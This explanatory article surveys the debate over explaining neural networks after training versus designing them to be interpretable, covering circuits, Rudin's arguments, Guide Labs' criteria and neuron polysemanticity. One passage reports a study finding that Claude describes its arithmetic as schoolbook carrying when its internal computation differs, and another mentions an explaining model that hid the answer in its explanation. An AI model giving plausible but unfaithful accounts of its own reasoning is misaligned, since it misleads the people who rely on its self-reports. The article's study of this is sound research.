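# Post-hoc interpretability and the limits of explaining a model after training

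## What does it mean to explain a model after it has been trained?

Post-hoc interpretability is the attempt to explain a machine-learning model after it has been trained, using methods that played no part in the training. Most of the work concerns neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output through long chains of simple arithmetic. Language models such as GPT and Claude are neural networks, as are most image classifiers. Developers usually train a network only to perform well, and they or others look for an explanation afterwards. Some researchers argue that explaining a model only after training cannot work reliably, and that interpretability has to shape the architecture, the data or the training objective from the beginning. This alternative is called built-in interpretability, or intrinsic, inherent or by-design interpretability. Others reply that researchers have already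 recovered real mechanisms from trained models. The strength of each side's case depends on what training leaves in the model and on what counts as an explanation.

### What training fixes and what it leaves open

A network contains a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which start out random. During training, the network processes examples, and a formula called the loss measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. An algorithm then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. For most language models, the desired output is the next word of an existing text. Once the developers stop training, the weights no longer change.

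Training does not record why the final weights work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, observes that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Many different rules can produce the same low loss. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) describes a hypothetical image classifier whose training pictures contain no orange objects except basketballs. The classifier may learn to call every orange thing a basketball, and it will still score well on pictures from the same collection held back for testing.

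Lipton also describes a real case in which a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Those patients had survived more often, presumably because doctors treated them more aggressively. The pattern in the records was real, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first might have denied patients with asthma the care that produced it.

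Explaining a trained model takes more than access to its weights. Anyone who has the weights can read all of them and record every intermediate number the network computes on a given input, which is far more access than a neuroscientist has to a brain. But a complete record of the arithmetic is only a longer way of stating that this input led to this output. It does not identify which numbers mattered or what they stand for. Running the network on a new input gives one more output, but not a rule that covers the inputs nobody has tried.

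### One sentence through a small model

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains much of how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes one type of sentence. One such sentence begins "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the natural next word is "Mary".

The text first becomes a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network replaces each token with a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. These lists are the first activations. (An activation is any number, or list of numbers, that a network computes internally while it processes an input.) The lists then pass through 12 layers. Each layer has an attention part and a second part called an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron, and each part reads the current lists and adds something to them. If $h_{\ell}$ stands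 for the lists after layer $\ell$, then, leaving aside a rescaling step,

$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_{\ell} = h'_{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell}).$$

The final lists are therefore the original lists plus everything the layers added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. It lets them ask what a single part contributed, although each part's contribution depends on what earlier parts added.

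The attention part moves information between positions. In GPT-2 small it has 12 attention heads per layer, or 144 in all. At each position, a head computes a weight for that position and each earlier one, then brings in a mixture of information from those positions in proportion to the weights. A head "attends to" a word when it gives that word's position a high weight. The MLP part works on each position separately and computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of trained weights, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are trained constants, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on one number at a time. Each entry of $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$ is a neuron, whose value may be large on some inputs and close to zero on others.

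After the last layer, the network converts the list at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues found that across 100,000 sentences of this type, GPT-2 small scored the correct name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time and gave the correct name an average probability of 49%.

Everything in this description except the success rate would also be true of a network with random weights. An explanation must also describe what these particular weights do. According to Wang and colleagues, some heads are active at the second "John", attend to the first, and signal that the name is a duplicate. Other heads, active at the end of the sentence, use this signal to make a third group attend less to both occurrences of "John". This third group attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output. So the procedure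 is to find the names, drop the one that occurs twice and output the other.

The account names 26 heads and gives each a role, which a list of activations would not do. But it is incomplete, because Wang and colleagues did not analyse the MLPs, and the model could no longer do the task when they knocked out all the MLPs after the first layer.

### The question asked and the time of asking

Lipton distinguished transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else we can learn from the model.

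Transparency in this sense has several levels. A model is simulatable if a person can work through its entire calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, such as whether one can prove that it will reach a unique solution. Post-hoc explanations include verbal justifications, visualisations and lists of similar cases, and they may be informative without revealing how the model works. Lipton remarks that if people can be explained at all, it is only post hoc, since how a person makes a decision may be quite different from how they explain it.

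Simple models do not automatically pass these tests. A linear model computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and with enough inputs nobody can hold the whole sum in mind. Its weights can also be misleading. For example, the weight that connects vaccination with flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age or infancy.

Later authors mostly distinguish post-hoc from built-in explanations by when the explanation is created. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) defines post-hoc explanations as those that researchers create after training, for a model built without regard for explanation. A built-in explanation is part of the model's architecture. The classical example is a decision tree. An example among neural networks is the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts a set of concepts that people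 named in advance and then computes its answer from them.

The two divisions differ. The account of GPT-2 small is post-hoc in time, since nobody trained the model with it in mind, but it still answers Lipton's question about transparency. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proposes another test, which counts a method as built-in if its readable components are part of the computation, so that changing them changes the output. On its own, this test would also count the heads that copy names, which are part of the computation even though nobody designed them. Timing is the safer criterion, because what matters for the dispute is whether a demand for readability influenced the weights at all.

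### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computed, and plausible if it convinces its readers. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on distinguishing the two because an explanation can have either quality without the other.

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude, Anthropic's language model, adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. When asked how it got 95, Claude describes the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic's researchers examined the activations and found two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and one that determines its last digit. Claude's explanation is plausible but, if the researchers are right, unfaithful to the computation that produced the answer. Anthropic suggests that the model learned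 to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance.

The proviso is needed because the evidence against Claude's description comes from another post-hoc method. Anthropic says that this method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short inputs, and may introduce artefacts of its own. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train language models generally favours plausibility in the models' explanations of themselves, and that most evaluations of such explanations look at plausibility too.

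Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, since nothing prompts the judge to doubt it.

People also cannot detect the fault by inspection. Someone who could judge whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions does not help either. Jacovi and Goldberg construct a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights, reject the others and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights had anything to do with how the model reached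 its answer.

Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, which depend on assumptions. Barez and colleagues point out that models with identical behaviour can implement radically different computations, one using robust features and another a brittle shortcut, and a good method should then explain them differently. This makes it seem doubtful that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, a common assumption which implies that any method explaining two such models differently is unfaithful.

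Other tests assume that similar decisions on similar inputs come from similar reasoning, or that the parts of an input contribute independently. The second assumption underlies tests that delete the supposedly important words to see whether the decision changes. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, since different tests may capture different aspects of it and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

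### The main families of methods

The sentence about Mary and John can illustrate the methods that recur in the dispute. Attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output; "Mary" might score high and "store" low. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations, such as whether a name has occurred before. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers look for directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and they hope that each direction corresponds to a feature, or a property of the input that the network represents internally. A circuit, such as the 26 heads in GPT-2 small, is a subset of the network's parts and connections that its proposers say carries out a particular behaviour.

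These methods support claims of different strength. An accurate probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. To show that it does, researchers need to intervene by changing an input or an activation and observing how the output changes.

### Three strengths of the claim

The case against explaining models after training has weak, middle and strong forms, and evidence can support one form without bearing on another.

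The weak form of the objection is that post-hoc explanations come without a guarantee. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) grants that each kind of post-hoc method can succeed in principle, but objects that ordinary training optimises only prediction, so nothing ensures that the model will have the structure the method presupposes. A successful explanation does not refute this, since a method can succeed without a guarantee. Defenders of post-hoc work can accept this objection and reply that they check their explanations case by case.

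The middle form of the claim is that current methods often fail. Guide Labs, the company behind that paper, says in its announcement *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* that post-hoc work provides "partial, often unreliable glimpses". The company builds interpretable language models, so it stands to benefit if the claim is accepted. The claim is empirical and could hold for attribution but not circuits, or for some purposes but not others, and better methods could make it out of date.

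The strong form of the case against post-hoc interpretability is that no method can explain a model that was not trained to be explainable. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues report this as the founding belief of the camp that favors built-in interpretability, and cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin for it. They do not adopt it themselves, and think that neither this camp nor the post-hoc camp has been fruitful. The failures of existing methods cannot establish the strong form, because the next method might work. Establishing it requires an argument that covers every possible method. A single faithful explanation of an ordinary model would be enough to refute it.

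Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information, which means that the two will diverge on some inputs. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and want researchers to measure faithfulness by degrees, for a given task or range of inputs. If the strong form of the claim demanded perfect faithfulness, it would probably be true, but it would count equally against explanations of models with built-in interpretability, which often contain opaque parts. It would therefore give nobody a reason to plan for explanation before training. The version worth testing is that post-hoc methods can never be faithful enough for a particular use.

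## Why do some researchers hold that explanation must be planned before training?

The best-known argument for planning concerns decisions about bail, medical care and credit. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that organisations should not make such decisions with a black box when an understandable model would predict as well. She used "black box" to mean a model that is either too complicated for anyone to understand or a trade secret. She argued that explaining the black box afterwards does not help, because the explanation must be wrong somewhere. She also argued that an understandable model of equal accuracy often exists. The two claims are independent, and only the claim about error bears directly on post-hoc explanation.

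### An explanation that matched the model everywhere

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model, $g$, that imitates most of the behaviour of the original model, $f$. If $g$ matched $f$ completely, we could use $g$ and discard $f$. So as long as anyone still needs $f$, there must be inputs on which $g$ misdescribes it. If $g$ is right for 90% of cases, a judge or doctor cannot be sure that the present case is one of them.

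Anyone who can run both models on a case can check whether their outputs agree. But the models may reach the same output for different reasons, which worries Rudin more. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model to explain COMPAS. That model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too, even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems not to be linear and may not use race at all. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so an imitation can use race to reproduce the scores of a model that never receives it as an input. She would rather call such imitations "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

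The COMPAS example is strong evidence against inferring a model's reasons from its outputs, but weaker evidence against methods that examine activations. According to Rudin, the documentation of COMPAS indicates that people could understand the model if the company published it. ProPublica had difficulty because the model was secret, whereas researchers who study an open network can read every weight.

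The argument about replacement also leaves more room for post-hoc work than it first appears to. Imagine a network that receives strings of eight binary digits and learns to answer "yes" when the number of 1s is even. After training, someone proposes the rule "count the 1s and check whether the total is even", and it matches the network on all 256 possible inputs. Rudin would say that the network was interpretable in that case and that we may as well use the rule. But nobody planned this, and someone had to discover the rule after training. Her argument therefore does not exclude the possibility that some trained networks have short and exact descriptions. It classes them as interpretable once somebody finds the description. (The network might also have memorised the 256 answers, and then the rule would be a perfect imitation and a false account of the computation.)

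### Many equally accurate models

Rudin's other claim rests on what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after the film whose characters give incompatible accounts of the same events. Very different models often fit the same data about equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines the Rashomon set as the models whose training loss falls below a chosen threshold. If $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models under consideration, $L$ the training loss, $f^*$ the best model in the class and $\varepsilon$ the extra loss we are willing to accept, we can write it as

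$$R(\varepsilon) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon \}.$$

Rudin argues that a large and varied set of good models, called a Rashomon set, probably contains some that people can understand. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) gives assumptions under which the set provably contains simpler models. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) illustrates the geometric idea. Suppose that every model in a complicated class is within $\delta$ of a model in a simpler class, and that the Rashomon set contains $k$ non-overlapping balls of radius $\delta$, where a ball consists of all the models within $\delta$ of a central one. The centre of each ball then has a simple neighbour inside that ball, and therefore inside the Rashomon set. Since the balls do not overlap, at least $k$ of the good models are simple.

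Some of Rudin's cases bear this out. CORELS, an algorithm she helped to develop, searches for a list of if-then rules $f$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f \text{ misclassifies example } i] + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{size}(f).$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, an additional rule must reduce error by at least one percentage point to be included. On data from Broward County in Florida, CORELS produced a model with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet its rates of true and false positives on the same data are similar. In 2018 the company FICO ran a credit-scoring competition in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. One team submitted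 an interpretable model instead, which performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

These are predictions from tables of meaningful facts about people, and Rudin has since explained why the argument works best there. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) argues that noise makes the Rashomon set large. People with identical records go on to do different things, so no model can predict them perfectly and many models do about equally well. A picture of a chair, however, always shows a chair. The effect may be weaker for problems without noise, and Rudin counts both vision and language among them. She accepts that enormously complicated networks dominate both fields.

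Her classification fits image labelling better than language model training. She defines a problem as noisy if the input does not determine the answer, and the beginning of a sentence seldom determines the next word. Yet large networks predict the next word far better than simple models do. If next-word prediction is noisy, then noise alone is not enough for a simple model to perform well. The other assumption, that every complicated model has a simple model close to it, is more likely to be wrong.

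The case for interpretable vision models rests on working examples as well as on noise. Rudin describes image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a typical blue jay, and add up the similarities to reach an answer. They were about as accurate as the ordinary networks from which their designers derived them. *Interpretable Machine Learning* takes such results as evidence that deep vision networks have Rashomon sets too. But these classifiers are less interpretable than three rules about age and offences, because an ordinary network still computes the lists of numbers that they compare.

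Even where a readable model exists, finding it may be hard. No known method is fast in every case for the optimisation problem that CORELS solves. The existence of a readable model also does not show that the unreadable ones are hard to explain. It does give developers a reason to make a different choice before training, since a loss that measures only accuracy gives them no basis for preferring one member of the Rashomon set to another.

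### What ordinary training does not reward

Guide Labs, whose business is interpretable language models, objects to post-hoc methods because training for prediction does not reward the structures these methods need. One structure that Madsen, Ismail and colleagues name is a set of internal variables that correspond to things people recognise. Researchers who use probes or sparse autoencoders hope to find such variables, but the loss is just as low if the network distributes the information in some other way.

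Another is a meaningful reference input, the value that stands in for a missing part of the input. To ask how much the word $x_i$ contributed to the score $\ell_y$ of an output $y$, we can compute

$$\alpha_i = \ell_y(x) - \ell_y(x_{\setminus i}),$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the same text with the reference input in place of the word. If the network never met that replacement in training, the difference may reflect its response to a strange input and not the importance of the word. Verbal reasons have a similar problem. Training a model to produce convincing explanations does not tie those explanations to the activations that produced the answer, as Claude's account of its addition showed.

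Guide Labs adds that a faithful explanation would apply only to the network that training happened to produce, and that another network with the same accuracy might need a contradictory explanation. This is inconvenient for a company that retrains its model every few months and wants to keep its explanations. But the contradiction is not evidence that either explanation is wrong, because networks with the same accuracy may compute their answers differently.

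The main difficulty for the argument is that a network may acquire a structure nobody rewarded. OpenAI did not train GPT-2 small specifically to have attention heads that copy names, but Wang and colleagues found some, which presumably formed because they help to predict the next word. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues write that the structures post-hoc methods look for "were never created". This does not follow from the fact that the training objective did not ask for them, as Madsen, Ismail and colleagues imply when they concede that post-hoc methods can succeed. The argument they can defend is about guarantees, and they state precisely what those guarantees would have to cover.

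### Five conditions for an explanation

Guide Labs calls a model inherently interpretable only relative to a type of explanation and a family of interventions. The training procedure must produce models that meet five conditions.

1. Nativeness: the variables that the explanation names take part in computing the output.
2. Agreement: the explanation correctly predicts, within a stated tolerance, how much an intervention will change the output.
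3. Validity: training has prepared the model for the altered inputs or activations that the interventions create.
4. Interpretation: the verbal description of each variable tells people correctly what the variable encodes.
5. Coverage: the named variables account for at least a stated share of the output, and the explanation reports the remainder.

Agreement has an exact form. Let $\Delta\ell_y$ be the change in the score of output $y$ when someone carries out the intervention, and $\hat{\Delta}\ell_y$ the change that the explanation implies before anyone runs the altered model. With a tolerance of $\xi$, the condition is

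$$|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta} \ell_y| \le \xi.$$

In an invented example, a model given the text "After the match, the crowd left the" assigns "stadium" a score of 8.0. One explanation attributes 3.0 of the score to a variable for sport, 2.5 to one for buildings and 1.5 to one for crowds, leaving 1.0 unexplained. A second attributes 0.5 to sport, 2.5 to buildings and 4.0 to crowds, also leaving 1.0 unexplained. Both explanations add up to 8.0 and account for 87.5% of the score, so they pass a coverage threshold of 80%. They can be tested further by setting the sport variable to zero and running the model again. If the score falls to 5.1, the change is −2.9. The first explanation predicted −3.0, an error of 0.1, which passes if the tolerance is 0.2. The second predicted −0.5, an error of 2.4, so it fails even though its arithmetic had shown no problem.

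An explanation can satisfy the inequality and still mislead. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues imagine a variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The explanation would correctly predict the effect of changing the variable, but people would misunderstand what they had changed. Interpretation fails here even though agreement holds. Validity would fail if the test changed the variable to a value far outside those seen in training.

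Guide Labs' recipe for meeting the conditions changes the data, the architecture and the objective. Mostly automatic annotators label the training text with concepts. The model's output score becomes a sum of contributions from those concepts plus a remainder, which gives nativeness and exact agreement. Training on texts with hidden words gives the model a familiar way to represent absence. Extra loss terms keep the concepts close to their labels and prevent the remainder from contributing most of the score. The company has trained a language model called Steerling-8B this way. It says developers can also use the recipe to fine-tune an existing model, but with weaker guarantees, because fine-tuning rearranges representations that have already formed.

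The recipe's guarantee covers only particular questions, such as how much a concept contributed to a word. Guide Labs says the recipe does not make every neuron or attention head understandable. The network that computes the concepts can remain opaque, so someone who wants to know how the model decided that a text was about sport would still need another method, very likely a post-hoc one.

### Knowledge without a guarantee

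Researchers can also investigate most of the five conditions in a network that wasn't designed to be explained. In the account of GPT-2 small, the heads take part in the computation. Researchers can disable them and compare the result with the account's prediction. They can also measure how much of the behaviour the account leaves out. Validity is harder to establish. Guide Labs considers an edit to concept variables valid if the new values stay within the model's normal range. Activations copied from another sentence may each meet that standard but form a combination with the rest of the network's activations that the network has never produced. Researchers can therefore gather evidence that an explanation is good, but only case by case, and the evidence may not extend to new inputs.

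In their paper on the two paradigms, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues concede that nobody can prove a great post-hoc method will never appear. But they say that without guarantees it is impossible to know when someone has proposed a faithful one. Applied strictly, that standard would rule out most experimental knowledge. Their better evidence is that researchers have repeatedly proposed a method, accepted it and then discovered that it was unreliable. This record justifies suspicion of the next method and a demand for harder tests, but a method could still pass them.

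Defenders of post-hoc explanation can point out that natural scientists explain a good deal about cells and the weather, even though nobody designed them to be explained. Oh (2024) develops a version of this reply in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*. Scientists often learn from models they know to be false in detail, and some philosophers hold that such simplifications can give real understanding. Oh argues that post-hoc explanations can do the same if researchers admit that the explanations are approximate and test the hypotheses they suggest. His defence covers models that scientists train to predict natural phenomena. He sets aside generative models, including language models.

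Oh has since narrowed the defence himself. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that even a perfectly accurate model and a perfectly faithful explanation of it would not be enough to tell a scientist how the phenomenon itself works. Accuracy compares the model's outputs with what happened, and faithfulness compares the explanation with the model. Neither comparison tests whether the process inside the model matches the process in nature. An account of a circuit gives more information than a list of input scores, but only about the network. A perfect explanation of the pneumonia model, for example, would have revealed its rule about asthma but not the medical care behind the pattern.

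This restriction does not weaken the analogy with science when the network itself is the object of study. Oh and Jin say that claims about a phenomenon need support from outside the model, such as experiments on the phenomenon. If the phenomenon is a neural network, researchers can run such experiments as often as they like. The analogy shows that a system can be explainable even if nobody designed it to be. It does not show that attempts to explain neural networks will succeed, since some of the systems that scientists study are intractable.

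How good an approximation has to be depends on its use. Guide Labs' definition includes a tolerance and a coverage threshold, so an explanation can meet it without being perfect. Rudin mentions a network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared in some images and indicated the type of equipment. She says that with an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", this would not have gone unnoticed. An explanation only needs to be right about one word to expose that fault, but it would need to be right about everything that could matter to certify that the network has no such faults. An approximation with errors in unknown places cannot provide that assurance. Rudin's warning therefore applies much more strongly to relying on an explanation to approve a decision than to using one to look for mistakes.

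### Doubts about the division itself

A model planned to be readable can still be hard to understand. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, point out that a decision tree is transparent at any size, but that nobody can take in a very large one. After training, an algorithm can extract a few relevant rules from the tree, or find the smallest change to a person's details that would alter the result, and these explanations are still true of the tree. People can misread even a small tree. Sokol and Vogt cite an experiment in which people tended to pick the feature at the top of a tree as the most important, which it need not be.

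Sokol and Vogt suggest asking where an explanation gets its information. An explanation that comes directly from the model and uses the model's own features can be truthful no matter when someone extracts it. There is no such assurance for one that comes from a separate imitation of the model or from a different representation of the data. The source of an explanation is more relevant to Rudin's objection than its timing, because her argument concerns separate imitations. Sokol and Vogt still see a use for planning, since they consider models that obey the constraints of their domain the best choice for fields such as medicine, provided that the designers also think about who has to understand them.

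The distinction is also unclear for models designed to be interpretable. Gao and colleagues describe models that route information through named concepts but let some of it pass through an unlabelled side channel to preserve performance. Part of such a model is as opaque as any other network. They also accept that post-hoc methods that intervene on a model's internal components describe it more faithfully than methods that only imitate it. They still object that the findings are so fine-grained that researchers struggle to combine them into an account of the whole model.

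Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues side with neither camp and want a new paradigm. They criticize built-in interpretability because designers often constrain only part of a model and then make claims about all of it. For example, neural module networks answer a question with a readable sequence of steps such as "filter" and "find the largest number", but each step is a black box that may not do what its name suggests. Companies also rarely have the expertise to build custom models, and prefer to adapt general-purpose ones.

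Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues describe three alternatives. Developers can train a model together with an explanation method so that the method's explanations become faithful, although in early attempts the explaining model learned to encode the answer in its explanation. They can train a model on inputs with parts missing, so that deleting a supposedly important word becomes a fair test of its importance. Guide Labs adopted this idea in its own training. Or they can train a model to state its reasons along with its answer, though Madsen and colleagues know of no way to ensure that those reasons are faithful. The three alternatives do not require a special architecture, unlike the built-in models the paper criticises. But each changes the training for the sake of the explanation, so the proposals support Rudin's view that explanation should be planned.

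## Are the units inside a trained network readable?

Guide Labs' objection to post-hoc work assumes that ordinary training leaves a network without internal variables that people can recognise. Neurons are the obvious candidates, since each is a single number with a fixed place in the computation. In the early 2020s, much of the field concluded that neurons were too tangled to read one at a time. Nick Cammarata, who had helped establish that view, withdrew it on 15 October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argued that he and others had misread the main evidence for a tangle, and that people can understand most neurons as they are. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup, and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

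### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Much of the older evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014. Cammarata, Chris Olah and others tried to work out what its neurons do, partly by looking at the images that activated each neuron most strongly. Some neurons were easy to name, such as those that respond to curves. But neuron 4e:55 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model, researchers later found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Neurons that respond to several seemingly unrelated things are called polysemantic.

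A polysemantic neuron makes a network's computation hard to follow. If a later part of InceptionV1 gives 4e:55 a positive weight, that part may be using evidence of a cat or of a car, and the weight alone does not show which. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes such neurons as a significant barrier to the original attempt to explain the model through circuits of neurons.

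Neurons in language models looked less interpretable. In 2023 a team at OpenAI that included Cammarata used GPT-4 to label the neurons in GPT-2 XL automatically. GPT-4 received pieces of text together with a neuron's value at each token, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. It then guessed the neuron's values from the description alone, and the description scored higher the closer the guesses were to the real values. Cammarata recalls that about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. He adds that when Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer model the same year, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, which meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

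Neither result ruled out that the neurons had simple descriptions. A low score in OpenAI's procedure could also mean that GPT-4 had missed a good description, or had found one but predicted the neuron's activity badly from it. But the low scores were easy to accept because there was already a theory that neurons should lack simple descriptions.

### Three features in two numbers

The theory is superposition. It holds that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues studied the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) by training very small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. If $x$ is the list of features, $W$ a table of weights and $b$ a list of constants, the network computes

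$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b),$$

where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others alone.

Suppose there are three features and $h$ has room for only two numbers. The network can give each feature a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

$$w_1 = (1,\,0), \quad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,-\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

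The network stores a set of features by adding their directions to get $h$. To read feature $i$ back, it multiplies $h$ by $w_i$ entry by entry and adds the results. The same calculation gives 1 for a direction with itself and −0.5 for a direction with either of the other two. This description leaves out the constants $b$ for simplicity.

If only feature 1 is active, with the value 1, then $h = w_1$ and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the reconstruction is perfect. If features 1 and 2 are both active, $h = w_1 + w_2$. Their readings are each $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, half the true value, and feature 3's reading is −1, which ReLU sets to zero. If all three are active, their directions cancel and $h$ is zero, the same as when none is active.

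Whether this storage is worth its errors depends on how often features coincide. Say each feature is active with probability $p$, independently of the others. A network that keeps features 1 and 2 in perpendicular directions, and always outputs 0 for feature 3, has an expected squared error of $p$. The triangular arrangement makes a squared error of 0.5 when two features are active and 3 when all three are, so its expected squared error is

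$$3p^2(1-p)\cdot 0.5 + p^3 \cdot 3 = 1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3.$$

With $p = 0.01$ this comes to about 0.00015, compared with 0.01 for dropping a feature, so the overlapping arrangement is about 66 times better. With $p = 0.5$ it comes to 0.5625, compared with 0.5, so dropping the feature is better. Features in language and images are mostly sparse, since nearly all possible features are absent from any one text. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks learned overlapping arrangements when the features were sparse, but represented only the most important features when they were often active.

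More directions can share the same plane, but this causes more confusion between them. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of five concepts in two neurons, where "dog" and "heart" together might come out as "apple". There is less confusion in spaces with many dimensions, because they have room for a great many directions that are almost perpendicular.

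If the two numbers in $h$ are neurons, both are polysemantic, since each one's value changes with at least two of the three features. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that some neurons must be polysemantic whenever a network represents more features than it has neurons. But polysemantic neurons don't show that a network has more features than neurons. A network could store two features in two neurons along the diagonal directions $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, and both neurons would respond to both features even though each feature could have had its own neuron. Still, Elhage and colleagues considered agreement with observations of polysemantic neurons the best validation of their toy models. That validation therefore depended heavily on whether neurons such as 4e:55 really combine unrelated things.

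### What cats and cars have in common

Cammarata now thinks that unit 4e:55 does not respond to unrelated things. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes the essay in which Cammarata describes opening the unit's picture grid, which he had seen hundreds of times. He spent a few seconds asking what one thing it might show and saw a V shape, which appears in both a cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle.

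People are good at finding a common thread in a list after the fact. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, all of which are produced in Italy. The example is meant to show that a seemingly random list can have a hidden order, but it also shows how easily a clever reader could invent one. The V-shape explanation is more credible because it makes further predictions. According to *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. If the neuron simply mixed cats with cars, we would not expect it to respond to a pool table.

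Cammarata has since qualified the reading. *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, from Head Topics, reports that a revision of 30 October says the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V is the feature they share. This is a better answer to the objection that the mixture is arbitrary than to the objection that the neuron has two meanings.

He calls such cases recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect something related as well. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic, although each step was reasonable. Recursive generalization groups features because they are related, whereas superposition groups them because they rarely occur together and so rarely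 interfere.

Cammarata supports this with two more findings about InceptionV1. In 2019 he and Olah had found a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature where later neurons could recover it, and they presented the circuit as the original example of superposition. When Cammarata re-examined it, he found that no later neuron reads the combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

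He also retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, with architectural improvements that engineers had since devised to help deep layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but he judges 99 to 100% of those in the retrained model's last layer to be easy to interpret. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. The small versions had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger version had several for particular kinds, but these neurons did not combine unrelated things.

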